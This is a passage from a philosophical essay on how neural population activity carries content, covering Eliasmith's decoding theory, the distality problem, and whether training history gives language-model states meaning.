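where αⱼ is the neuron's sensitivity to y, βⱼ is a constant background input, and F is whatever curve turns total input into firing. To pass x on unchanged, put the decoded estimate Σᵢ kᵢaᵢ in place of y:

bⱼ = F[αⱼ Σᵢ kᵢaᵢ + βⱼ] = F[Σᵢ ωᵢⱼaᵢ + βⱼ], with ωᵢⱼ = αⱼkᵢ

The variable no longer appears, leaving a sum of the sending neurons' activities, each multiplied by the strength ωᵢⱼ of its connection to neuron j. If the decoding weights for x² replace kᵢ, the connections pass on x² instead of x.

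If two receiving units in the example copy the first pair, their sensitivities are 1/2 and −1/2 and their background input is 1/2. The first receiving unit then has connections of 1/2 from a₁ and −1/2 from a₂. When the eye is at 0.2, this unit gets 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, which equals a₁'s activity at that position.

A decoding weight kᵢ depends on one sending neuron and the variable to be recovered, while a connection weight ωᵢⱼ also depends on the receiving neuron. Two groups of 100 neurons may have 10,000 connections between them, but recovering a single variable from the sending group takes only 100 decoding weights. An anatomist could measure the connections but would not find a decoder among them. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that each connection "folds" the decoding and the encoding into a single number.

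The unused "blue" state in Section 2 seemed to show that decoders must be ones the system itself applies. The equation makes that idea precise, because the connections contain the decoder. But the connections don't completely determine the decoder, since doubling every kᵢ and halving every αⱼ leaves every connection the same.

The ambiguity goes beyond the choice of units. Suppose the connections use the decoding weights for x², where x is position. The receiving neurons then represent the square of the position, and their responses are linear in it. But we could equally well say they represent the distance from the centre, with curved responses, since the wiring and firing would be the same.

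The connections do provide a reason to prefer linear decoders. In this model, a receiving neuron first adds up its weighted inputs, so a weighted sum is the only decoding it can perform in one step. A linear decoder misses some of the information present in the activity. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), a nonlinear decoder was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than a linear one, in one set of comparisons, at classifying images from the fixed outputs of artificial networks. If content includes only what the next stage can use directly, that extra information is not yet part of the content.

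### From positions to images

The same equation works for more complicated variables. If each weight kᵢ is a list of numbers instead of a single number, the sum is a vector, which can represent, for example, an eye's horizontal and vertical position. The neuroscientist Apostolos Georgopoulos used this method to decode neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Each neuron fires most for arm movements in a particular direction. According to Eliasmith, Georgopoulos multiplied each neuron's firing rate by its preferred direction and added up the results. This predicted the arm's movement well, even though the preferred directions were not the best possible weights.

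If each neuron's weight is a curve instead of a number, the weighted sum is also a curve. Eliasmith's example is an area of the parietal cortex where each neuron responds most to objects near a particular position. The area can register several objects at once, so a single number for "the position of the object" does not describe it well. A curve over all positions can have a peak for each object, and a wide peak can indicate that the object's position is uncertain.

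An image is also a function, since it has a brightness at each point. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, a paper on artificial vision, reconstructs images by giving each retinal cell a small pattern of light and dark, multiplying each pattern by its cell's response and adding up the results. This is only a stand-in for what the brain does, because nobody knows how the brain interprets those responses. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* reconstructs images from activity in the visual cortex in two steps. It first uses weighted sums of neural activity to estimate the strength of each of 1,248 features, which are small striped patches, and then reconstructs the image from those features.

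The higher-order vehicles can themselves be the parts of a further sum. Eliasmith illustrates this with four equations:

x = Σₙ aₙkₙ

y = sin(x)

S = Σₙ yₙbₙ

Z = Σₙ Sₙcₙ

The first step recovers a variable x from neuron activity. The second takes the sine of x, and the third adds many such sines with weights bₙ to make a signal S, much as a sound is the sum of pure tones. The fourth combines several signals, which might describe different attributes of the same input, into Z.

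The sine is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum of the original activities. Without a nonlinear step, the first equation could have given everything in S directly. The step from S to Z is linear, so Z only groups what is already in S.

Suppose one population of neurons carries x, another carries y, and the two variables vary independently between −1 and 1. A weighted sum over both populations can give a function of x plus a function of y, but its best estimate of the product xy is the constant 0. A third population can do better if its units respond to x + y and to x − y, because xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²] and nonlinear responses can supply the squares, as before. "Furry and barking" is also a product if each property counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent.

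Eliasmith's remark that higher-order vehicles "really are a sum of their parts" is true only between one level and the next. A vehicle that represents dogs would be a sum of parts that each result from many nonlinear steps, usually in other neurons.

Eliasmith argues in the 2005 chapter that this hierarchy can describe all mental representations, because they are all some combination of numbers, vectors and functions. This is probably right, but a computer can store both a sentence and a photograph as lists of numbers, and this format does not explain what either is about. Eliasmith accepts that the hierarchy does not determine which description of a given brain area is correct.

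### What makes the higher level "virtual"

Eliasmith calls the relation between neurons and the variable they represent "virtual", because the brain does not represent the variable separately from the neurons' activity. This differs from light striking a retinal cell, where one physical thing changes another. The fish has about 40 firing rates and no separate record of eye position. The connection equation confirms this, since it describes all the effects the neurons have on each other without including x.

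He says higher-order vehicles are therefore "in some sense, up to us". Researchers suppose there is a variable, such as horizontal eye position, and group certain neurons together as its vehicle. They may base the grouping on anatomy, on what the neurons do, or on the practical ground that it makes a good explanation. He thinks the vehicle is more likely to be real the more these reasons agree.

He does not allow just any grouping. Nobody could see a dog without the light-sensitive cells of the eye, but no set of these cells is a "dog detector", because their activity depends much more on light in general than on dogs, and no other part of neuroscience supports the label. Other cases are harder. Neuroscientists largely agree about how certain cells in the visual cortex behave, but disagree about whether they detect edges or analyse the orientation of patterns.

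A virtual level need not be a fiction. One of Eliasmith's comparisons is with an object's centre of mass, which is itself a weighted sum, the average position of the object's parts with heavier parts counting for more. The laws of motion determine this point, so physicists don't choose it arbitrarily, even when there is nothing there, as in a ring.

The theory still needs an explanation of the system's behaviour that justifies picking out particular higher-order vehicles, as the laws of motion justify picking out centres of mass. Neuroscience has no explanation that well established for most of the brain. Eliasmith allows one level to be right while another is wrong. For example, when someone mistakes a cat for a dog, the retinal cells may still represent the light correctly. But if researchers could group the later cells differently, they could also disagree about whether the brain had misrepresented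 anything.

### Position or position squared

A variable must be specified before the equations can be solved for a decoder, because the best weights are those that minimize the error in that variable. So the decoder cannot make the firing represent position rather than, say, the square of position.

Eliasmith's rule is that the variable represented is the one that all the other decoded quantities are functions of. In the example, that variable is the position rather than its square, because the position determines its square, but squaring loses the difference between left and right. If all the positions were on one side of the centre, the position and its square would each determine the other, and the rule would not settle which is represented. The same problem arises for the position and its cube over the whole range.

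In such a tie, Eliasmith chooses the variable that is more useful to science. He reasons that animals represent the world, so a theory of what they represent should describe the world in the same terms as the other sciences. He adds that this does not require every property in current science to be real.

Usefulness is not always enough to identify what a cell represents. Wavelength and frequency are both standard scientific categories, and for light in a vacuum each determines the other, so a cell that responds to one also responds to the other.

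Eliasmith treats error as a matter of degree, and the choice between eye position and its cube changes the size of an error, even though both variables carry the same information. Suppose the eye is at 1 and the estimate is 0.9, or the eye is at 0.1 and the estimate is 0. The error in position is 0.1 in both cases, but the error in the cube of the position is 0.271 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

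A test based on the neurons would be more principled than one based on scientific vocabulary. When two variables determine each other, we could take the neurons to represent whichever one a weighted sum of their activity recovers more accurately. A weighted sum of the two straight-line units recovers x exactly, but its best estimate of x³ is 0.6x, with an error of about 0.15. The fish's integrator would also count as representing position, since its firing is proportional to position. Eliasmith does not propose this test, and it would not distinguish between two variables that a large population with varied responses can recover almost perfectly.

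Another option is to ask which errors matter to the animal. If a fish sees worse the further its eyes are from where they should be, error should be measured in terms of eye position. This would make the choice of measure independent of the researcher, but it requires knowing what the neural state is for, which decoders and mutual information do not specify.

The dependence on scientific convenience is harmless when the candidates differ only in their units, but not when the choice between them affects which errors are large, as it does with position and its cube.

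Eliasmith separates this problem from the mathematics. He writes in the dissertation that whether a cricket represents wind direction or something else depends on the best theory of cricket behaviour, while the general account of how it represents can stay the same either way.

### What the equations leave open

The decoding equation doesn't require a particular response function. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) points out that any neuron model can be used for the encoding. The neurons' activities only have to vary with x, in ways different enough from one another for a weighted sum to recover the desired quantity.

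Nothing in the equations is specific to biological material, either. The activity aᵢ could be a firing rate, a voltage on a chip or a number in a computer's memory. Eliasmith remarks that his equation for the receiving neurons "looks much like that for a standard connectionist network", an older name for an artificial neural network. In his simplest case, F is a straight line cut off at zero, like a₃ and a₄, and many artificial networks use units of this kind. Researchers who study such networks often treat a feature as a direction among the activations, which also involves weighted sums. Engineers have built hardware based on Eliasmith's equations, as in *A neuromorphic hardware architecture using the Neural Engineering Framework for pattern recognition* (2015).

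Eliasmith had this wider use in mind when he argued that neuroscience needs higher-order vehicles. He wrote that a description limited to individual neurons is so closely tied to the biology that it suggests no way to extend the theory to representation in anything else.

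## The case that the account applies to any physical system

A goldfish's integrator cells add up velocity commands to track the position of its eyes, and the iCub robot's network adds up motor commands to track the position of its head. The two have different parts, wiring and materials, but both sum movement commands into a position. If Eliasmith's theory applies at that level of description, it should apply to the robot as well as the fish.

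Eliasmith limits his four-part formula to nervous systems because philosophers of mind usually want to explain biological representation, and he gives no argument that the formula fails elsewhere. He prefers higher-order vehicles partly because he wants a theory that could extend beyond biology. He also thinks that descriptions of single neurons would fail to connect neuroscience with psychology and could miss laws that appear only at higher levels.

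### Multiple realizability

Multiple realizability, a well-known thesis in the philosophy of mind, supports the same conclusion. It holds that one kind of mental state can occur in many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the usual example of pain, which many philosophers think could be realized by very different physical states. In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties are multiply realizable. The thesis became a leading argument against identifying mental states with brain states, and for functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does.

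Fodor also concluded that psychology need not reduce to neuroscience. Eliasmith rejects Fodor's complaint, "Why, why, does everyone go on so about the brain?", but accepts his reasons for wanting higher-level descriptions.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realizability is as common as philosophers have assumed, or that researchers should expect to find many more cases. An older objection is that if all examples of memory are similar enough to count as one kind, they may share a physical property. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it. Neuroscientists have found that what the brain does depends on much more than all-or-nothing spikes, which makes Putnam's bet look less favourable.

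These objections damage claims about pain more than claims about content. Putnam needed the same mental state to occur in different materials, whereas Eliasmith's theory applies to other materials if they can stand in the same relation to the world. A robot could represent an angle without sharing any psychological state with a fish. But multiple realizability shows at most that a machine's material does not prevent it from having states with content, which is not enough to show that any existing machine has them.

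### Spaun and neuromorphic hardware

Engineers have tried Eliasmith's equations on things other than brains. Some have used neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, as in the 2015 architecture for pattern recognition. The best-known trial is Spaun, a software simulation of a brain with 2.5 million neurons, which Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Stewart and Eliasmith (2014), in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*, call these neurons "simple nonlinear components" and report 60 billion connections.

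Spaun's only inputs are small images of handwritten or typed characters, and it draws its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying digits, counting and answering questions about a list, and its builders change nothing between tasks. To remember a list, Spaun compresses each image into a firing pattern that describes what the digit looks like, then converts this into a pattern for the number itself. It combines that pattern with one for the number's place in the list and adds the result to its memory. When a question mark appears, Spaun extracts the numbers one by one and turns each into movements of the arm.

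Spaun identified 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen in training. The paper gives human accuracy as about 98%, but that figure comes from a study of a different collection of digits. On problems such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?", Spaun had an adjusted score of 88%, while people average 89% on the five items of a standard intelligence test that follow the same kind of rule. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It could not learn completely new tasks or move its eyes, and it had few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9. According to a talk summary from the Foresight Institute, a later version has 6.3 million neurons and can adapt to changes in how its arm moves.

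Spaun shows that population coding can support a range of behaviour without living cells, but this does not establish that its firing patterns have content. The researchers labelled one pattern "TWO" in the published recordings, but they computed that label with a decoder that Spaun does not use. If content requires use, the pattern's content must depend on the connections that turn it into a drawing of a 2. Spaun has such connections, so the pattern meets that requirement.

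It is harder to say what Spaun's states are about. The handwritten digits are scans of real ink, so energy has passed indirectly from the ink to the simulation. The arm, however, exists only as numbers in the computer that runs Spaun. We could count these numbers as part of Spaun's surroundings or as part of the computation, and the equations work equally well either way. But the arm's position could be a referent only if the numbers are part of the surroundings.

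### The theory without neurons

We can restate Eliasmith's theory with "unit" in place of "neuron". A unit is any part of a system whose activity varies and affects other parts. A vehicle is one or more units. The vehicle's referent is the set of causes on which the vehicle's activity depends most across all conditions. These causes must exchange energy with the vehicle and lie outside the system's own processing. The vehicle represents its referent as having the properties that the system's decoders recover from the vehicle's activity.

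To apply the account, someone has to specify the units, the boundary of the system and the range of conditions. There is more to decide for a machine than for an animal, where biology helps with all three. Neuroscientists agree that single neurons are functional units, the nervous system has a fairly clear edge, and the animal's usual surroundings suggest which conditions to count.

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. We could treat the strip and the switch as two units, with the bend as the strip's activity. Eliasmith describes a neuron that receives a signal about the amount of light and responds only when the amount is above a threshold. The switch responds to the strip's bend in much the same way, so it would ascribe to the room the property of being colder than, say, 20 degrees.

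What the thermostat represents depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose sunlight falls on the thermostat and warms the strip but not the room. If we count the strip's temperature as outside the system, that temperature is the referent, because the bend depends on it most, and the thermostat has made no mistake. If we count it as part of the system's processing, the referent is the air in the room, and the thermostat misrepresents it. The range of conditions we consider also matters, because the strip and the air would rarely differ in temperature in a house without direct sun.

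Some philosophers will think a theory is wrong if it gives content to a thermostat. Requiring that a system use the state doesn't exclude the thermostat, since its switch uses the bend of the metal strip. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, argue that informational theories apply too widely unless they limit which functional roles count. But they accept that even then, mindless systems such as plants have representations, and conclude that researchers still need to identify a distinctively mental kind of representation. A defender of transfer can likewise say that thermostats have representations without having minds. But calling a state a representation would then tell us very little about the system that has it.

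In the iCub's network, the natural vehicle is the active unit in each layer. Its activity matched the sum of the motor commands more closely than the angle of the head in the earlier measurements. If the system is just the network, the commands come from outside it, so they are the referent. If the system is the whole robot, the commands are part of its processing and cannot be the referent, which leaves the angle of the head as the best candidate. Eliasmith treats the fish in this second way, holding that the integrator cells are about eye position rather than velocity commands because the commands are part of the fish's computation.

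The theory requires energy to pass between the head and the active unit for the unit to be about the head's angle. The same motor commands move the head and change the active unit, so without the camera, the angle and the unit's activity could match without any energy passing between them. The theory would then imply that the unit is not about the head, even if it tracked the angle fairly well, just as neither of two people watching a cat has a brain state about the other's brain. The camera supplies a causal link, because light from the dot pattern resets the estimate when the head points in a particular direction.

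Applying the account to a language model requires more decisions. The units could be individual artificial neurons or features that many neurons carry together. The model's output becomes part of its input as it writes, so its output might count as inside the system and the user's text as outside. The conditions could be the training text, the text users type or every possible string of characters. Suppose a unit responds to the word "python". In a collection of programming manuals, its activity would depend mostly on text about a programming language, and in a collection of zoology books, mostly on text about snakes. "All conditions" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the collection and how often each kind of text occurs in it.

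### Why the nearer cause seems to win

Even after we make these choices, the model's units seem to depend more on text than on snakes. The same problem arose with the dog and its image on the retina. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini, 2022) calls it the distality of content.

For Eliasmith's theory, the problem follows from the mathematics. Let W be something in the world, N the nearer cause, such as light or text, and V the internal state. Suppose W affects V only through N. We can divide the information that V carries about W and N together in two ways:

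I(V; N) + I(V; W | N) = I(V; W) + I(V; N | W)

Here I(V; W | N) is what V adds about W for someone who already knows N. This is zero, because everything that V carries about W came through N. So

I(V; N) = I(V; W) + I(V; N | W)

The last term cannot be negative, so V carries at least as much information about the light or text as about the world, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

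Researchers use the inequality for both brains and artificial networks. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) recommends it when nobody knows which feature of a stimulus matters to an animal, because a neural response cannot carry more information about any feature of the stimulus than about the whole stimulus. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies it to a chain that runs from objects to a network's input and then through its layers, so information about which properties belong to which object cannot increase from one layer to the next.

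Suppose people describe many scenes, half of which contain a dog. They mention a dog in 90% of the scenes that have one and 10% of those that don't. A unit in a language model is active for 95% of the descriptions that mention a dog and 5% of the others. The unit carries about 0.71 bits about whether the text mentions a dog, but only 0.42 bits about whether there was a dog. The event ratio, Eliasmith's other measure, is also higher for the text, at 1.9 compared with 1.72 for the dog. In general, at least one text will have an event ratio at least as high as the dog's, because the dog's chance of activating the unit is an average over the texts it might lead to.

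The dog can tie with the nearer cause only if I(V; N | W) is zero, meaning that once we know whether there is a dog, the details of the light or text make no further difference to the state. But when a cat in poor light triggers the dog state, the light does make a difference. So dogs could at best tie as the referent, and only for a state that misleading light never triggers, which means the theory could not account for the kind of error it was meant to explain.

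This objection applies to brains too, so it is not a special objection to machines. Artiga and Sebastián raise it about an area of the human brain that responds to faces. They argue that, even if we exclude the earlier brain states, the area's activity probably depends at least as closely on things that look like faces as on faces. Whether the account transfers to machines depends on whether a reply that works for brains also works for machines.

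### Eliasmith's replies

Eliasmith considers someone who sees a dog in a field and asks why the brain state is about the dog and not the photons that reach the eye. He points out that a photon no longer exists once the retina absorbs it, while the neurons keep firing. This rules out individual photons but not the whole pattern of light over time. He then supposes that the state depends equally on the dog and on a suitable set of photons, and gives three reasons to choose the dog. But these reasons apply only if the dependence is equal, and the inequality implies that the state depends more on the light than on the dog whenever the light can mislead the viewer.

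One reason to name the dog rather than the photons is that it is simpler, since the relevant photons have little in common except that they bounced off the dog. This is plausible for vision, but with a language model simplicity favours the nearer cause, because "text that contains the word 'dog'" is easier to specify than a dog.

Another reason is that dogs are also furry, noisy and smelly, so the state depends on more than light. A critic can combine the light, sounds and smells into a single nearer cause, to which the inequality still applies. Eliasmith replies that the dog is the source of them all. A weaker version of this reply applies to a model that receives only text. Such a model may have a unit that responds to "dog", "spaniel", the French "chien" and a description of a barking pet, all of which are about dogs.

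The third reason, and I think the best, is how the state is used. The dog state can lead someone to infer that the dog is vicious, and photons cannot be vicious. But this assumes that the inferred state means "vicious", and the same problem arises for that state. Action supports the reply better, because a person who backs away is avoiding the dog and not the light. This reply can also apply to a robot that moves around objects. If a language model only produces text, a critic can describe everything it does as prediction about text. For example, its dog state makes "barked" more likely as the next word, which is a fact about the text and not obviously about an animal.

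Eliasmith also describes how referents could be farther from the eye at later stages of the visual system. Cells in the retina are about the rate at which photons arrive. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to the orientation of an edge and are not much affected by illumination, so he takes them to be about something in the world. Further on, groups of cells may respond to a particular dog anywhere in view. The whole pattern of light would predict these later responses as well as the edge or the dog does, though no simple measure of brightness would. The argument therefore works only if we exclude complicated patterns of light as possible referents. Eliasmith can exclude them by preferring things that other sciences describe, but that preference does not exclude words, which a science also describes.

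Eliasmith's remarks on testimony suggest how text could link a language model to the world. He argues that people can learn about moon rocks from someone who has touched one, because energy passes from the rock to the speaker and then to the listener, with the speaker acting as a medium like air or light. By this reasoning, writers could link dogs to a language model. But a causal link alone does not make something the referent, since the listener's brain state depends more closely on the words than on the rock. If we exclude the model's input text as the referent by counting it as part of the computation, the next cause back is what the writers thought about dogs, and the dogs themselves are further back still.

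A different measure of information might help. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures what an agent with limited data can learn from a signal, and the data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. The paper uses it to explain why the internal states of BERT, a language model, are more useful than the original sentences although they contain exactly the same information. With such a measure, the nearer cause would no longer automatically score highest, but the distant cause would not be guaranteed to either, and the result would depend on what the agent already knew.

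Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2025) keeps mutual information but limits the candidates for a state's content to things that could help explain one of the system's cognitive capacities. This limit depends on what the state currently contributes to the system, so it could apply to a machine without a history. But it is then hard to say whether the capacity is recognising faces or recognising face-like images. Many philosophers would instead define a state's function by its selection history, so that a state is about dogs if the system kept it because it tracked dogs. As Artiga and Sebastián point out, if function picks out the distant cause even when the nearer one carries more information, it is unclear how much the account still depends on information.

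### How vehicles limit content

Eliasmith's claim that vehicles and contents are not independent might also seem to conflict with transfer. A written sentence and a video can both represent a flashing red light, but he considers the video better because it depends more closely on how the light flashes. If the vehicle affects what a representation can ascribe, it may seem that replacing neurons with chips must change the content.

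Changing a vehicle's material changes its content only if it affects the properties that limit content, which are how many states the vehicle can distinguish, how noisy it is and how its activity varies with what it responds to. A switch with two positions cannot represent a temperature of exactly 17 degrees, whatever it is made of. If the units on a chip had the same noise and response functions as the fish's 40 cells, a decoder could recover the same positions from them with the same precision. Content can therefore be independent of the vehicle's material even though it depends on the vehicle's form.

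The match also doesn't have to be perfect. Eliasmith illustrates concepts with a three-layer network that receives a number between 1 and 10, computes its distance from 2, and classifies anything from 1.80 to 2.20 as a 2. If another network's range started at 1.81, he would still say the two networks share the category, because they agree in almost every case. The same standard could apply to a brain and a machine.

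Cao's objection is more serious here than it was for the relation itself. If chemical signals and other processes beyond spikes affect what neurons can distinguish, a chip that copies only the spikes may not be able to carry some of the same contents. Its units could still represent eye position, or anything else for which spikes are enough. Researchers could look for any missing contents by comparing what the next stage can recover from the cells with what it can recover from the chip.

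## The view that training history gives artificial states their content

When a small dark object moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system sends a signal and the tongue darts out. Flies cause this signal, but so does a pellet on a string. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that base content on function, explains why the signal is an error when a pellet causes it. The signal helped the frog's ancestors because it carried information about flies, and frogs that caught flies left more offspring. Carrying that information is therefore the signal's function, so the signal represents flies.

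A function in this sense is an effect that explains why things of a certain kind are still around. Past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping is the function of every heart, even one that has stopped. This gives a standard of error that needs no designer or interpreter, only facts about the past. Functions can also lapse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. The wings of a penguin's ancestors had the function of flight, but its flippers no longer do, so some theorists count only recent selection.

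If learning can play the same role as evolution, the theory might cover artificial networks whose weights nobody chose. Its defenders would then have to show that training kept a network's internal states because they carry information about the world rather than about text.

### What the frog's signal is about

Fred Dretske held that information in the technical sense cannot be wrong, and he later combined it with the idea of function. In his account, a state indicates something if, under suitable background conditions, that thing is certain to be present whenever the state occurs. A representation is a state whose function is to indicate something, and it can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function.

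Dretske used certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a difficulty. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which also leads them down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because their ancestors found the sediment by following the field.

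This is the nearer-cause problem again. Dretske answered that a creature with determinate contents must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could be about. Critics doubt that this solves the problem, and the requirement seems to deny determinate content to innate perception.

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by starting with the mechanism that uses it. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that moves the tongue consumes it. The signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its survival. The tongue's job is to feed the frog, and the frog is fed by the fly rather than by the light reflected from it, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. The signal can be unreliable, as long as it was right often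 enough for frogs to benefit.

Millikan's theory can assign odd contents to brain states. The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrated this with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, which they enjoy. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because these kimu avoid the predators, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no predators here. Pietroski thinks it plainly means that there is something red.

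According to Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Karen Neander holds instead that a toad's state represents a small, dark, moving object, because the state's function is to respond to such objects. Much the same history can therefore be taken to support the content "fly", "frog food" or "small, dark, moving object". Even if everyone agreed that training gives functions to a network's states, they could still disagree about what those states represent.

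### Learning in place of evolution

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed that a system has the function of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome reliably in varied circumstances and some process has stabilised this behaviour. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the organism alive. A state's content then depends on which of its relations to the world explain how the system achieves the outcome. These relations can include correlation and matching structure.

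Learning from feedback is a fair description of how developers train a network. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection because it tends to keep weights that reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing. They see one important difference from evolution, since mutations are random whereas training moves the weights directly toward lower loss. They don't think this affects their argument, because either process creates a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

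This seems right about functions in general. Theorists had already accepted that functions can come from learning in animals, so the theory needs no special change to include machines. But the argument shows only that a network's states have functions of some kind, and a state whose only function is to help predict words might represent only words.

### A duplicate without a past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like the original. But no selection or learning shaped his brain, so on a strict historical theory his states have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find that hard to believe, since he could catch a ball as well as anyone.

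Coelho Mollo and Millière give a version of the story for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026). Suppose that developers train one model in the usual way, and a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights for a second, untrained model. The two models would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's answers would have meaning of their own.

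They argue that the duplicate has no causal links to the world when it comes into existence. This reason is weak, because as soon as people start typing questions about real places, the duplicate's states correlate with those places just as the original's do. They argue more convincingly that, without a history of selection, there is no objective basis for counting some of the duplicate's outputs as successes and others as failures.

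In another variation, the second model goes through training in text prediction but skips fine-tuning, and by luck ends up with the same weights as the first. It would have the contents that come from text prediction but lack those that come from fine-tuning, so two identical networks could share some contents and differ in others.

This drawback matters less in practice than these stories suggest. A copy of a trained model has its weights because training produced them in the original, so it can inherit the original's history, much as a frog inherits its ancestors'. Even the random duplicate would begin to acquire functions with a little training. But to find out what a network's states represent, researchers would need its training record as well as its weights. Anyone who thinks content should explain what a network can do now will find this strange, because networks with the same weights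 work the same way whatever their history.

### From the city to the network

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. A language model seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

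They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that only one matters here, the link between a representation and its referent. Linking a word to an image, a database entry or another word just raises the question of what that image, entry or word refers to. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

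On their theory, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of doing so because of past selection, and guides the system's behaviour through that information. A state in a language model might, for example, be active for statements about Paris, whether they mention "Paris" or "the French capital". Researchers have found comparable states in real models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

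The Paris state carries information about the city through the people who wrote the training text, much as Eliasmith's listener learns about moon rocks from someone who has touched one. If the Louvre had been in Lyon, the text would have been different, and so would the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which people can think about without having been near it.

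Goldstein and Levinstein add that the thing and the state can be linked without either causing the other. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

All this makes it easy for the Paris state to meet the first condition, but the state also carries information about the word "Paris", French grammar and what tourists like. Its training history has to determine that it represents the city rather than any of these.

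### Fine-tuning for true answers

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they fine-tune the model toward answers that people prefer, and one reason to prefer an answer is that it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on post-training.

Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers only for truth, and prefer "The Louvre is in Paris" to "The Louvre is in Lyon". A common method called direct preference optimisation changes the weights to reduce a loss for each pair. With a scaling constant set to 1, the loss is

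loss = −ln σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is how much training has increased the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. At the start, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, d is ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The method therefore favours weights that let the Paris state promote the true answer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the state the function of carrying information about Paris, because success depended on where the Louvre is, not just on which words tend to occur together. If the state later leads the model to put the Louvre in Lyon, it has failed to perform that function.

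In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between meaning and no meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive text without having any. The reply is good because a small change in training can change what counts as success.

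It is less clear that fine-tuning affects the Paris state in particular. Selection can maintain something it didn't create, so it isn't a problem in itself that the state already exists after pre-training. But if none of the judges' comparisons involved Paris, and every judgement would have been the same without the state, then fine-tuning didn't keep the state because of anything it did. Millikan allows new items to derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them, so a defender could say that fine-tuning selected a general mechanism for answering truthfully, and that the Paris state belongs to it. Whether a given model has such a mechanism is an empirical question.

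### Prediction as a means

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training may sometimes be enough. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because the position determines which moves are legal.

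The same could happen with Paris. In a story about someone who walks from the Eiffel Tower across the river, a model that encodes the city's layout can predict the next landmark better than one that encodes only how common each name is. The layout would then help explain why training kept the states that encode it.

Goldstein and Levinstein support this idea with an experiment in which researchers trained networks on symbols from a process with hidden states. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, even when these probabilities had an intricate geometric structure. So a network can learn about the source of its data as a means of predicting the data.

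Even without further training, a prompt might also set a task in which success depends on the world. For instance, it might list a few colour words with the matching amounts of red, green and blue, and leave the model to supply the amounts for "cyan". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can acquire functions from such examples while it is running. This stretches the idea of selection, because the model's weights don't change and the examples give no feedback on its own answer.

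They limit the argument from pre-training to narrow domains such as games, because a sequence of legal moves determines the position in a game exactly. Text about Paris also includes novels, jokes, old guidebooks and errors, and a good predictor has to allow for them all.

### Cameras and bodies

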